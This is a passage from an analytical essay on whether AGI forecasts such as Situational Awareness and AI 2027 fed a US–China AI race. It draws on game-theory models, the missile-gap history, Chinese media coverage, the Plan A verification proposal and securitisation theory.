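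Merton's bank example is a warning for the critics, because a story about a self-fulfilling prophecy can be plausible and still be a poor account of what happened. Biggs reviews statistical studies of American banks in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, and finds little evidence that runs often ruined solvent banks. The banks that failed had mostly been weaker to begin with.

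### From race rhetoric to one essay

The worry that talk of an AI race could do harm is older than the forecasting texts. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of the race narrative alongside those of an actual race. They worried that developers would neglect safety and that conflict would become more likely. The narrative can do damage even without a race, since a laboratory that wrongly believes a rival is close behind may cut short its safety tests just as it would if the belief were true. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI.

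The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, published a similar argument the following year. It said the real danger for each country was that countries convinced they were in a race would rush unsafe AI systems into use, not that it would fall behind (CNAS, 2019). That argument doesn't depend on AGI, and the same commentary said there was no need to fear a robot uprising.

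The political commentator Richard Hanania reviewed Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* soon after it appeared in 2024 and feared that the essay could itself make China concentrate on AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had already raised this problem with Aschenbrenner, who admitted that it was a difficult trade-off and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read him. Hanania expects that they will, but he doesn't think it will help. If American policymakers read the essay and come to see AI as mainly a matter of national security, he argues, Chinese officials will start to see it that way too, even if Xi Jinping never reads it.

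Hanania's reason is that governments often copy their peers instead of working out what would serve their interests. His best example is biotechnology. Some American supporters of genetic enhancement had warned that China would use it to get ahead because Christian or progressive objections would not hold it back. Yet after the scientist He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited babies, Western ethicists protested and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Hanania thinks that if Western governments had spent 20 years discussing genetic enhancement as a source of national power, China would probably have taken it up. He also points to China's one-child policy, which drew on Western alarm about population growth.

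Short timelines strengthen Hanania's case for discretion. If superintelligence is two or three years away, China has little time to notice and start a crash programme, so it might miss the chance altogether unless someone alerts it. He therefore wants American laboratories to improve their security quietly. But American AI companies were bound to attract attention, because they sell their models to the public and build data centres visible from orbit. The Chinese government would almost certainly have noticed ChatGPT even if it had missed Aschenbrenner's essay.

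### How a changed belief changes a decision

For a forecast to cause a race in the way Hanania describes, American officials have to read it, believe it and act on it. Chinese leaders then have to notice what the Americans are doing and respond by racing too. If each of these five steps had a 70 per cent chance of happening, given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be only about 17 per cent. Someone who thinks a race might end in extinction could still find that risk too high.

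A simple game with invented numbers illustrates how a belief could turn into a decision to race. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country, and the game looks the same to the other.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The country holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **The country races** | 3 | 1 |

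Both countries like joint restraint best, and each does worst if it holds back while the other races. This makes the game a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Let *p* be a country's estimate of the chance that its rival will race. Holding back is then worth 4(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, so holding back is better as long as *p* is below one half.

Suppose that officials begin with *p* at 0.3. Holding back is worth 2.8 and racing 2.4, so they hold back. They then read a persuasive essay about Chinese ambitions and raise their estimate to 0.6. Holding back is now worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so they race, although nothing has changed in China. If the Chinese government reasons the same way and sees the Americans start, its own *p* rises to nearly 1, and it races too. The essay's forecast has then come true, and each country gets 1 instead of the 4 it would have had if both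 had held back.

Suppose the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5 because officials have come to believe that whoever builds AGI first will dominate the world. Racing is then better by exactly 1 whatever the rival does, so *p* no longer affects the decision and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Officials who see the game this way would race even if they were certain that China would not.

A text can therefore encourage racing by changing beliefs about either the rival or the prize. Smaller changes to the prize matter too. If racing alone is worth 3.5, the game is still a trust dilemma, but the country should race once *p* exceeds one third. Officials who put *p* at 0.4 would switch from holding back to racing without learning anything new about China.

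Fear of coming second has a similar effect. If officials value holding back while the rival races at −3 instead of 0, because they expect it to lead to a permanent dictatorship, a one-in-five chance that the rival races is enough to make them race. Biggs explains bank runs similarly. A depositor who withdraws money needlessly loses very little, while one who ignores a true rumour loses everything, so even a doubtful rumour can empty a bank. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

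But a text can also make racing look worse. If officials come to expect a race to end in disaster, and the value of both countries racing in the original game falls from 1 to −1, holding back becomes better by 1 whatever the rival does. *AI 2027* could push readers in either direction, depending on which parts they believe. It depicts China stealing American models and a technology that decides who rules, which are reasons to race, but also a race that kills almost everyone.

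### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Researchers disagree about which game describes the situation. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that it is a trust dilemma, starting from the premises of people who want to race. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are reasonably rational, understand what superintelligence would do, and care above all about their own survival.

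From these premises, they argue that winning would be far less attractive than it sounds. Another country would see a technology that could cancel its nuclear deterrent as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. If the project survived, its owners would have to control a hastily built system stronger than all the world's armies. If they succeeded, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. That would make a coup much easier, so an American project meant to protect democracy could end it.

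They consider three ways a state could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals could be unaware of what superintelligence means, but then it would have no rival to race against. The state could hide its project, but the construction and electricity use would probably give it away. Or its rivals could stay calm because they expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. This is a good argument against Aschenbrenner's comfortable lead of two years, since such a lead would alarm a rival. It is weaker when applied to a country that races only to keep up.

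Katzke and Futerman's example of a trust dilemma gives each state 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. (The printed table fits their explanation only if the column player's number comes first.) With these values, a state should hold back unless it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is above about 89 per cent. They conclude that governments could cooperate even with far from perfect ways of checking on each other. But the threshold is high because of the large gap between 10 and 2, so it depends on their argument that winning alone would be almost worthless.

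Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. If it puts the chance that China will build at 5 per cent instead, it will hold back. On premises that Katzke and Futerman accept, a forecaster who raised that estimate from 5 per cent to 20 would have caused the United States to build superintelligence.

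*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a report from the American policy research institute RAND, uses game theory to argue that the United States and China can face a prisoner's dilemma. In RAND's summary, each country may go as fast as possible because it fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge. This assumes that whoever moves first gains a large advantage. RAND also allows that both governments could decide that the risks of going fast outweigh that advantage, which would make cooperation possible. Racing alone would then no longer be worth more to them than joint restraint, and the game would stop being a prisoner's dilemma. The RAND report and *The Manhattan Trap* therefore differ mainly over how governments would value moving first, and much less over the logic.

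A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the two countries, played once. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth in the model, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for racing to argue against it. They attribute four assumptions to its supporters: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and another country is racing or likely to. They then model the choice as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone.

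The last of those assumptions doesn't fit a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, racing is the better choice whether or not the rival races, so advocates of racing don't need to show that China is doing so. Yet American advocates constantly mention China, usually as the main reason the United States can't slow down. If that is their main reason, they are treating the situation as a trust dilemma, and evidence that China isn't racing ought to change their minds. Someone who would race regardless of China should say so and defend the value of the prize.

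Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country can influence whether its opponent races, so it shouldn't treat *p* as fixed. A government that starts racing as a precaution makes its opponent more likely to race. All these models also simplify heavily. They treat each country as a single player with settled preferences, although American companies race one another and the US government has changed its chip policy repeatedly.

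### What American officials read and did

In November 2024, five months after *Situational Awareness*, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security effects of trade with China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This is the clearest case of an official American body explicitly calling for a race to AGI. In an article criticising the recommendation, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused China hawks of manufacturing an arms race. According to Mateusz, who wrote about the race for the research group Convergence Analysis, Lovely found that the commission cited no evidence for its claims that the Chinese government intended to develop AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz thinks that following the commission's advice could well start the race that the commission claimed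 to be responding to.

It is much harder to show that Aschenbrenner caused the recommendation. Mateusz names *Situational Awareness* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as the two documents that did most to spread the case for racing, and the timing fits. But the commission's job is to look for dangers from China, so it could have found one without an essay. In an online argument about who was to blame, one participant thought Aschenbrenner's essays had probably been influential, and another wrote that the background work predated his involvement but didn't say whose work it was. These comments are slight evidence either way. Drafts or correspondence from the commission could settle the matter, but without them his influence is a reasonable guess.

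The recommendation also had little effect on policy. Katzke and Futerman wrote a month later that the idea of racing to superintelligence was gaining influence in American politics but had not yet had much effect on military or industrial policy. They distinguished it from the more common view that the United States should stay ahead of China in technology generally. Officials did adopt the language of a race. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote its claim that it is "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win. But the US government had not created a state project to build AGI, and it had loosened controls on the chips that China would need for one.

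There is better evidence that *AI 2027* had a powerful reader. In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had interviewed earlier. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and wondered whether Americans would end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if they paused and China didn't.

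This shows that the scenario reached the White House and that at least one senior reader, Vance, was not persuaded that a pause was possible. It does not show that the scenario gave him his fear of China, which had been part of his politics for years. His answer is still uncomfortable for the scenario's authors, who meant the race ending as a warning, because his reason for doubting that the government could stop was much the same as the one its characters give for carrying on. But his reason was about what China would do, so he was describing a trust dilemma, and a pause might have met his objection if the US could see that China was observing it.

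Some exercises at RAND come closer to testing how beliefs about AGI affect policy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on discussions in which participants recommended American responses to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. This is what the game predicts when the prize gets bigger. However, Biggs would want a proper experiment to assign those beliefs at random, and these exercises did not. People who already favoured aggressive policies may also have been quicker to believe in a first-mover advantage.

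### What reached Chinese readers

Some public evidence shows how Chinese readers received *AI 2027*, but very little shows how Chinese officials did. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025) examines nine articles, videos and discussions, mostly from the first few days after publication. The most prominent was an article that ran on WeChat, Sina Finance and The Paper, a state-regulated news site. It described the scenario as a doomsday timeline and summarised it month by month, but cut every reference to China from that timeline. Its readers therefore learned that AI might take over the world in 2027, but not that the scenario showed China racing to build it.

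Other versions had similar gaps. Someone posted 46 minutes of a podcast with Kokotajlo and Alexander on the video site Bilibili, with Chinese subtitles, ending before the part about the race with China. A columnist at Tencent News left out the geopolitics but kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026, and joked that this had happened early. The only complete Chinese translation had 105 views. According to the study, most authors probably censored themselves, but it can't rule out instructions from editors or the state.

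People discussed the scenario openly and in detail on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. The thread had more than 155,000 views within days, even though the study generally found little interest. Many commenters objected to the portrayal of China as the enemy. Some thought the forecast was meant to influence American policy, and a few wanted their own government to become more hawkish in response. These are only comments on a website, but they show how a forecast of hostility can make some readers more hostile.

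The *AI 2027* website was available in China without software to get round the censors, even though one of its endings includes the fall of the Communist Party. The study suggests watching whether that changes. If the authorities began consistently blocking foreign AGI forecasts, it could mean that they had come to see AGI as a matter of national security. They were not blocking them in April 2025, but that may be partly because the site had too few Chinese readers for censors to bother with.

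None of this tests Hanania's argument very well, because he thinks Chinese leaders learn from American policy and not from the texts. A better test is how those leaders acted after two years of American talk about winning. They showed little interest in AGI and obstructed purchases of Nvidia's chips, which counts against his argument. The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 look more like a response, but the US had by then restricted chip exports to China for four years, and those restrictions are a more obvious cause than an essay. The claim that Chinese leaders will race to AGI because Americans predicted a race remains a conjecture.

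Chinese leaders could react to American actions without sharing American beliefs. In Biggs's example, police who expect violence from an unruly crowd attack it, and the crowd fights back without sharing the police's view of it. American chip controls similarly give China a reason to build its own chips, whatever its leaders think of AGI. That produces competition over chips, but for an AGI race, Chinese leaders would also have to believe that AGI was within reach, or at least fear that the Americans were about to get it.

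### The missile gap

The missile gap is a case in which a mistaken belief about a rival fed an arms race. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* compares the AI race to the late 1950s, when American policymakers began to fear that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. The Soviets had launched the first satellite in 1957, and American intelligence estimates suggested that they could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles, fewer than the United States.

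The Kennedy administration built up its forces anyway, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union expanded its own arsenal and had roughly caught up by the end of the 1960s. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, described most of Merton's sequence in a 1967 speech. He said that the Americans would not have needed such a large arsenal if they had known more about Soviet plans, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

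The case also shows how hard it is to blame a race on a forecast. The Americans got some of their false belief from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who had boasted about Soviet missiles. The Soviets had other reasons to build, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis. And the American programme continued after the photographs had disproved the gap, because by then it had money, contractors and political support. Correcting a false belief may prevent a race if it happens early, but may do very little a few years later.

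The Soviet Union responded to American missiles in silos and on submarines rather than to speeches about a missile gap. Congress has not funded the AGI programme that the commission wanted, so China has had no such state project to respond to. Chinese leaders can, however, see American companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. If they do decide to race, that spending will probably have alarmed them more than anything Aschenbrenner wrote. The forecast of a race would then be self-fulfilling in Merton's sense only to the extent that fear of China contributed to the spending.

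## The reply that the race was already under way

Defenders of the forecasting texts argue that Americans were treating AI as a race with China long before 2024, so the texts only described a race that already existed. They also argue that people can't avoid a danger unless someone describes it. The first claim can be checked against dates, but the second is harder to judge because it depends on what an author was trying to do and what readers took away.

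### Race talk from 2017 to 2022

American fears of losing an AI race go back to 2017, according to the history in Transformer. That year, China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles noticed at once. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and compared the contest to the space race.

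Also in 2017, Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its chief executive, met American intelligence officials and asked for billions in government funding. He said his company needed the money to keep pace with an "AGI Manhattan Project" that was already under way in China. The New Yorker later reported the meeting, along with one official's conclusion that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman was therefore telling US officials about a Chinese race to AGI seven years before Aschenbrenner did.

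Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used China in 2018 to argue against regulation. Testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that if the US restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". The following year the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military.

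In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not prepared for Chinese competition. It recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and 20 months before *Situational Awareness* was published.

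This chronology settles part of the dispute, because texts from 2024 and 2025 can't have caused a rivalry that had already produced a presidential chip policy. It also comes from people with no wish to help the forecasters. Yi-Ling Liu based her Transformer article on a paper she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and other critics of the race narrative.

But the history is almost entirely American. Its only Chinese item is the 2017 plan, which set a goal 13 years away and was about leadership in AI generally. The history shows that Americans believed in a race and had begun to act on that belief, but not that the two countries were racing to AGI.

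### What the earlier history leaves open

A critic can accept all these dates and still say that the forecasters changed the race. Zuckerberg was talking about products and Esper about weapons. The 2021 commission wanted money and export controls, but by November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted a national programme to reach AGI first. During those three years, at least some people in Washington came to see AGI as the goal of the race, and the deadline moved from 2030 or later to a few years away.

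The forecasting texts are one possible cause of this change, but ChatGPT is another, and it came first. Transformer reports that important members of the Biden administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release. Three ideas became popular in policy circles: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would gain lasting dominance. Aschenbrenner's essay contains all three, but he didn't have to introduce them. Amodei likewise credited his "entente" strategy to a RAND draft. Both writers gave a persuasive public version to readers who had never seen a RAND draft, and Aschenbrenner's included a date.

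There is some evidence that ideas about AGI influenced policy even earlier. Transformer says that fear of AGI partly drove the Biden administration's strategy of containing Chinese AI, and it cites a report in WIRED that traced the chip controls to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford and had worked for the 2021 commission. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that worries about global catastrophes, had funded the think tank. (It is also Transformer's main funder, under its new name, Coefficient Giving.)

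These connections show that people familiar with the ideas were close to the decision, but someone who has studied existential risk can also want chip controls for ordinary military reasons. The Commerce Department publicly defended the controls by citing Chinese weapons, military planning and surveillance. Transformer's own chronology also says that short timelines spread among officials after ChatGPT, which was released after the controls were announced. Internal memos from 2022 could show whether beliefs about AGI were decisive.

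If fear of AGI did help to produce the 2022 controls, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo are not personally to blame, because they were describing a policy that others had already made. But the case against short-timeline thinking in general would be stronger, because earlier people who shared their beliefs would be partly responsible for the race.

The defence is strongest for the race between companies. In September 2025 Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI and was in a good position to know, told the interviewer Rodriguez that people at the leading laboratories described their plan as building superintelligence before China and then beating China. He added that they say little about this in public, so *AI 2027* depicts what "beating China" might involve. But his account is about American intentions and gives no reason to think that anyone in China had the same plan.

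### Prediction, recommendation and warning

A prediction is a claim about what will probably happen, and others can check whether it did. The value of a recommendation depends on what would happen if people followed it. A warning is a prediction made in the hope that people will prevent the outcome. Besides being accurate, it has to convince them that the danger is real and that they have some way to avoid it.

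In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that people sometimes combine prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. "We emphatically are not doing this," they write, adding that they hope the events they depict will not happen. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that company leaders were saying openly that they were a few years from superhuman AI, and that he wrote partly "to sort of wake up the world".

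The footnote is a good answer to anyone who thinks the authors wanted a race, but not to the more serious charge that they might cause one by accident. The team's long reply to critics, posted on its blog in 2025 a few weeks after the release of *AI 2027*, doesn't address that charge. It deals mostly with timelines, bottlenecks and whether China would fall behind.

The defence that dangers need describing helps Aschenbrenner less, because he also recommended a race. His only known direct reply to the charge is his brief admission to Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that there was a trade-off. He doesn't seem to have published a fuller answer since, but one can be reconstructed from his essay. He expected progress in AI to alert both governments anyway. If he was right, the essay could alert China only a little sooner, and in exchange it would give the Americans time to secure their laboratories.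 He also wrote that the US government was already starting to move, and praised the chip controls as prescient, so he saw himself as speeding up something that had already begun.

The weakness in this answer is that the essay was only worth publishing if it could prompt a government to act before events did, and it's hard to see why it would do that in Washington but not in Beijing. Aschenbrenner could reply that early notice is more useful to the country with secrets to protect. But by his own account, Chinese spies could easily steal those secrets until the laboratories improved their security, so early notice was very useful to China too. Security was slow to improve. More than a year after the essay, Kokotajlo said that security staff at the companies assumed the Chinese Communist Party had already got in and could take whatever it really wanted.

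### What readers took from the warning

Critics of *AI 2027* reply that a vivid story persuades people whatever its author intends. One argued in a 2025 online exchange that readers had generally treated the scenario as a recommendation, and as a cautionary tale about China more than about unsafe AI. This critic blamed the writing, saying that the arms race, with its spies, stolen models and midnight decisions, drives most of the plot, so a reader needs some prior interest in AI safety to see that safety was the point. The critic also noticed that only American AI turns out to be trustworthy, so the safe outcome and the American victory are the same.

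The critic's main evidence was an interview with Vice-President Vance, who had read the scenario and still worried about what China would do during a pause. Another participant thought it remarkable that Vance didn't reject a pause immediately, because Washington had spent more than a decade treating every new technology as something in which it had to beat China. Both readings fit the interview, since Vance worried about both losing control of AI and losing to China, and didn't know which was worse. But one reader's response can't show how millions of others reacted. Nobody seems to have tested the scenario's effect on readers, though it would be inexpensive to, for example, ask people what they think of a treaty before and after reading it.

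One problem with *AI 2027* as a warning doesn't depend on guesses about its readers. The scenario deliberately left out what people should do. That suited a prediction, but it left readers with one ending in which everyone dies and another in which the United States wins after a last-minute pause. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the second was a "terrifying path" that nobody should aim for. A reader who wanted to avoid the race had no example to follow and could reasonably conclude that the choice was between winning and losing.

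### The objection that *AI 2027* understated the race

Other reviewers thought Kokotajlo and his co-authors had made the competition look too mild. Max Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, where he speaks only for himself, he expects fiercer competition and a more impressive China. He argues that it was "very wrong" to give one American company a lead of three months or more. Researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results, so he expects several companies to stay close together. He also thinks China could catch up or even take the lead by August 2027 if it merged its laboratories and the Americans didn't.

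The authors replied that most industries have a technological leader, even if only by a few months, and that during an intelligence explosion a few months would become a large gap in ability. After hearing similar doubts about China from others, including the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, they wrote another post, *Why America Wins*, to defend their forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures blogging and AMA* describes it as explaining why they expected the US to stay ahead in the near future and what could change that.

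However, Harms sometimes agrees more with the China specialists than with the scenario. He is sceptical of the chapter in which China "wakes up", because societies usually change their minds gradually. He expected Chinese leaders to be content for the time being as fast followers, building more infrastructure as the West did and stealing algorithms when they could. He wasn't convinced that they would nationalise AI research in 2026, and by December there was no public sign that they had.

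Harms also answers the worry about self-fulfilling forecasts. He agrees that people shouldn't assume they have to race or that binding agreements are impossible. But he thinks forecasters should tell the truth, and he considers the scenario's race ending far more likely than its slowdown ending. He also thinks people will abandon racing only once they all know why it is a bad strategy, and that scenarios like this one help spread that knowledge.

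Honesty is a good reason to publish an unwelcome forecast, but it justifies only the parts for which there is good evidence, and Harms himself doubted the part about China waking up. It also doesn't determine what a forecast should emphasise. *AI 2027* could have presented the Chinese government's failed attempts at a treaty as dramatically as its theft of Agent-2 without changing any probabilities.

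### *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026 Kokotajlo, Larsen and four co-authors published *Plan A*, which they introduced in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement as "a recommendation, not a prediction". *AI 2027* had not included a recommendation. *Plan A* is also a scenario told year by year, but this time the American government makes good decisions. Other countries still follow their own interests and try to cheat when it benefits them. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the arrival of superintelligence at 2030 in their baseline, but in the scenario the US and China delay it until 2040.

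The story has American presidential candidates debating five policies in 2028. Kokotajlo described them in an interview with Lawfare that August.

| Plan | What the United States does | How it deals with China |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence at full speed | Tries to get there first |
| C | Slows down by a few months for safety | Spends part of its lead, which Kokotajlo puts at about six months |
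| B | Slows down somewhat more | Slows China by force, with anything from strict chip controls to sabotage or military strikes |
| A | Slows down for about a decade | Makes a deal that each side can verify |
| S | Shuts development down | Makes a deal to stop |

In 2024, Aschenbrenner advised building a lead and using some of it to proceed more cautiously, which is close to Plan C. *Plan A* rejects that approach. It also rejects a full shutdown, mainly on the grounds that such an agreement would be unstable.

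Their deal starts with the two governments jointly controlling the supply of new AI chips, which they could do because only a few companies design the chips and only a few factories can make them. They would find most existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres the size of small cities. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team expects to account for 98.5 per cent of them. The chips would go to data centres that inspectors from both countries could audit. In the centres that serve customers, conversations would stay private, and slow connections between the chips would make training very inefficient. Research and training would happen elsewhere, and companies would have to publish all of it.

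Neither country would have to trust the other. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise a long interview with Kokotajlo, report that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. According to Alexander, getting ready would take a year or two. China could still hide the remaining 1.5 per cent of its chips, but the authors calculate that a secret project of that size would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. Meanwhile, the two countries would together raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause at the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment.

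If the deal collapsed after several years, a new race could be much faster, because the world would have far more chips. Kokotajlo guesses that 100 times as much computing power would speed up AI research roughly tenfold. He therefore wants each country to be able to destroy the other's new data centres with a built-in switch. For anyone who distrusts the switches, he suggests that the Americans build their data centres in Mongolia and the Chinese build theirs in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them.

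Alexander thinks China might accept because it has the same reasons as the US to fear uncontrolled AI, and because a country losing a race benefits from an enforced tie. The second reason assumes that Chinese leaders think they are losing a race to superintelligence. If they have other priorities, as the specialists say, a tie is worth less to them, though they would still gain from a limit on what the Americans could build.

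The authors don't expect this to happen. Rodriguez and Cox give their odds as 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A or something like it, while Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports individual estimates of 3 to 15 per cent. He also cites their estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would fail or be seriously impaired within ten years. He objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects more narrowly that the plan explains in detail how the governments would see what everyone was doing, but has no procedures for deciding what to allow. That is a serious gap, since two governments with perfect information could still disagree about whether a new kind of training was safe.

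### Whether Plan A answers the charge

*Plan A* is hard to dismiss as evidence of what the authors want. People who hoped to start a race would not spend a year working out how to inspect Chinese data centres and let China inspect American ones. It also gives readers a way to end the race, which *AI 2027* didn't, and careless readers may be less likely to misunderstand it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists what most people will remember, and the first two items are that AI should slow down and that this needs a deal with China. Axios' *First look* (2026) likewise described a proposal to delay superintelligence and spread power across more companies and countries.

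But it came 15 months after *AI 2027* and kept the language of a race with China. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had helped the team criticise and improve its drafts, objected to that language. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo thinks the team inadvertently reinforces a harmful narrative and should deny its premise, because a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo answered that policymakers already think in terms of a race, so his team tries to "meet them where they are" and show them a way out. But he said of Ngo, "maybe he's right about that". Larsen also told Ngo that Washington already thinks in terms of a race. Mowshowitz has long disliked the race framing, but he sides with Larsen and predicts that most readers would dismiss a scenario without it as unrealistic.

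A reader who commented on the team's announcement doubted that politicians think this way. Most of them, the reader wrote, see AI and China as separate issues, and the plan works only if the country's leaders have adopted the AI safety community's belief in a race to superintelligence by 2028. One comment is weak evidence against people who talk to officials regularly, but it points to a tension between Kokotajlo's two explanations. He wrote *AI 2027* to wake people up, and he says he uses the race framing because Washington already believes in it. Both can be true if officials believed in a technological rivalry with China but had not yet thought about superintelligence. In that case the scenario presented that rivalry to them as a race to superintelligence, which is how the critics say the forecasts changed the race.

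Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about a different part of the plan. In *Plan A*, nothing important happens until the US and China reach their agreement, and he told Lawfare that he may regret this. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. China hawks say the US can't regulate its companies until it is sure China will do the same, but he argues that Americans want regulation for reasons that have nothing to do with China, and that a working system at home would make a deal easier to get.

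This addresses the critics' concern more fully than *Plan A* did, because the US could begin to slow down without waiting for its rival. It also suggests an answer to Vance's question about what happens if the Americans pause and the Chinese don't. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so that slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too.

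## Whether the texts made cooperation harder

If Kokotajlo is right that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, the United States could begin to slow down by itself, but it would probably need an agreement with China to stay slow for years. Critics say the forecasting texts made such an agreement harder to reach. This could be true even if China never races towards AGI, because officials who come to see AI as a question of national survival may stop considering joint restraint. The critics mostly have Aschenbrenner in mind, since he advised against seeking an early treaty, while Kokotajlo and his co-authors have designed one in *Plan A*.

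### Securitisation

Political scientists call the process behind this worry securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of a "referent object", usually a state, and says that only extraordinary measures can save it. The attempt succeeds only if the audience agrees. The issue then leaves ordinary politics, and governments can do things that voters or parliaments would normally refuse.

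Whether people treat something as a security matter depends on more than how many people it kills. Gideon Futerman, a critic of Aschenbrenner who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, gives the example of a country that builds a coal power station near its neighbour's border. The pollution kills ten of the neighbour's citizens a year, yet nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the station. If the country fired a missile that killed five people, an attack on the launch site would surprise nobody. The theory doesn't imply that threats are imaginary or that emergency measures are always wrong. Futerman's other examples include the Covid lockdowns and detention without trial for suspected terrorists, and many people support one of these measures but oppose the other.

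The referent object, meaning whatever is said to be threatened, can also be larger than a state. Buzan and Wæver call such cases macrosecuritisation. Officials who read the same forecast about superintelligence could disagree about whom it threatens. Those who think uncontrolled AI threatens everyone might accept inspections, shared limits or a moratorium, while those who think a Chinese superintelligence threatens the United States might accept secrecy, huge subsidies and a faster programme.

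### Futerman's case against Aschenbrenner

Futerman published his criticism in mid-2024, soon after *Situational Awareness* appeared. He argues that states tend to fail to deal with threats to all humanity when national security becomes their main concern, and that Aschenbrenner presents superintelligence as a matter of national security. Because experts can influence whether governments see it that way, Futerman concludes that the essay makes restraint less likely and the world it describes more likely.

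He takes the history from Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, soon after finishing a dissertation on the subject. An obituary, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, includes its abstract. Sears asks why states so often do too little when credibly warned that humanity's survival is at stake. No world body can act on humanity's behalf, so he thinks the outcome depends on the great powers, which can agree if they see the danger as shared but fail when they fear "the Other" more than the danger itself.

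Futerman lists ten of Sears's cases, from atomic energy to biodiversity loss. He counts four as at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. National rivalry therefore doesn't always prevent cooperation, and he criticizes Aschenbrenner for choosing the approach with the worse record.

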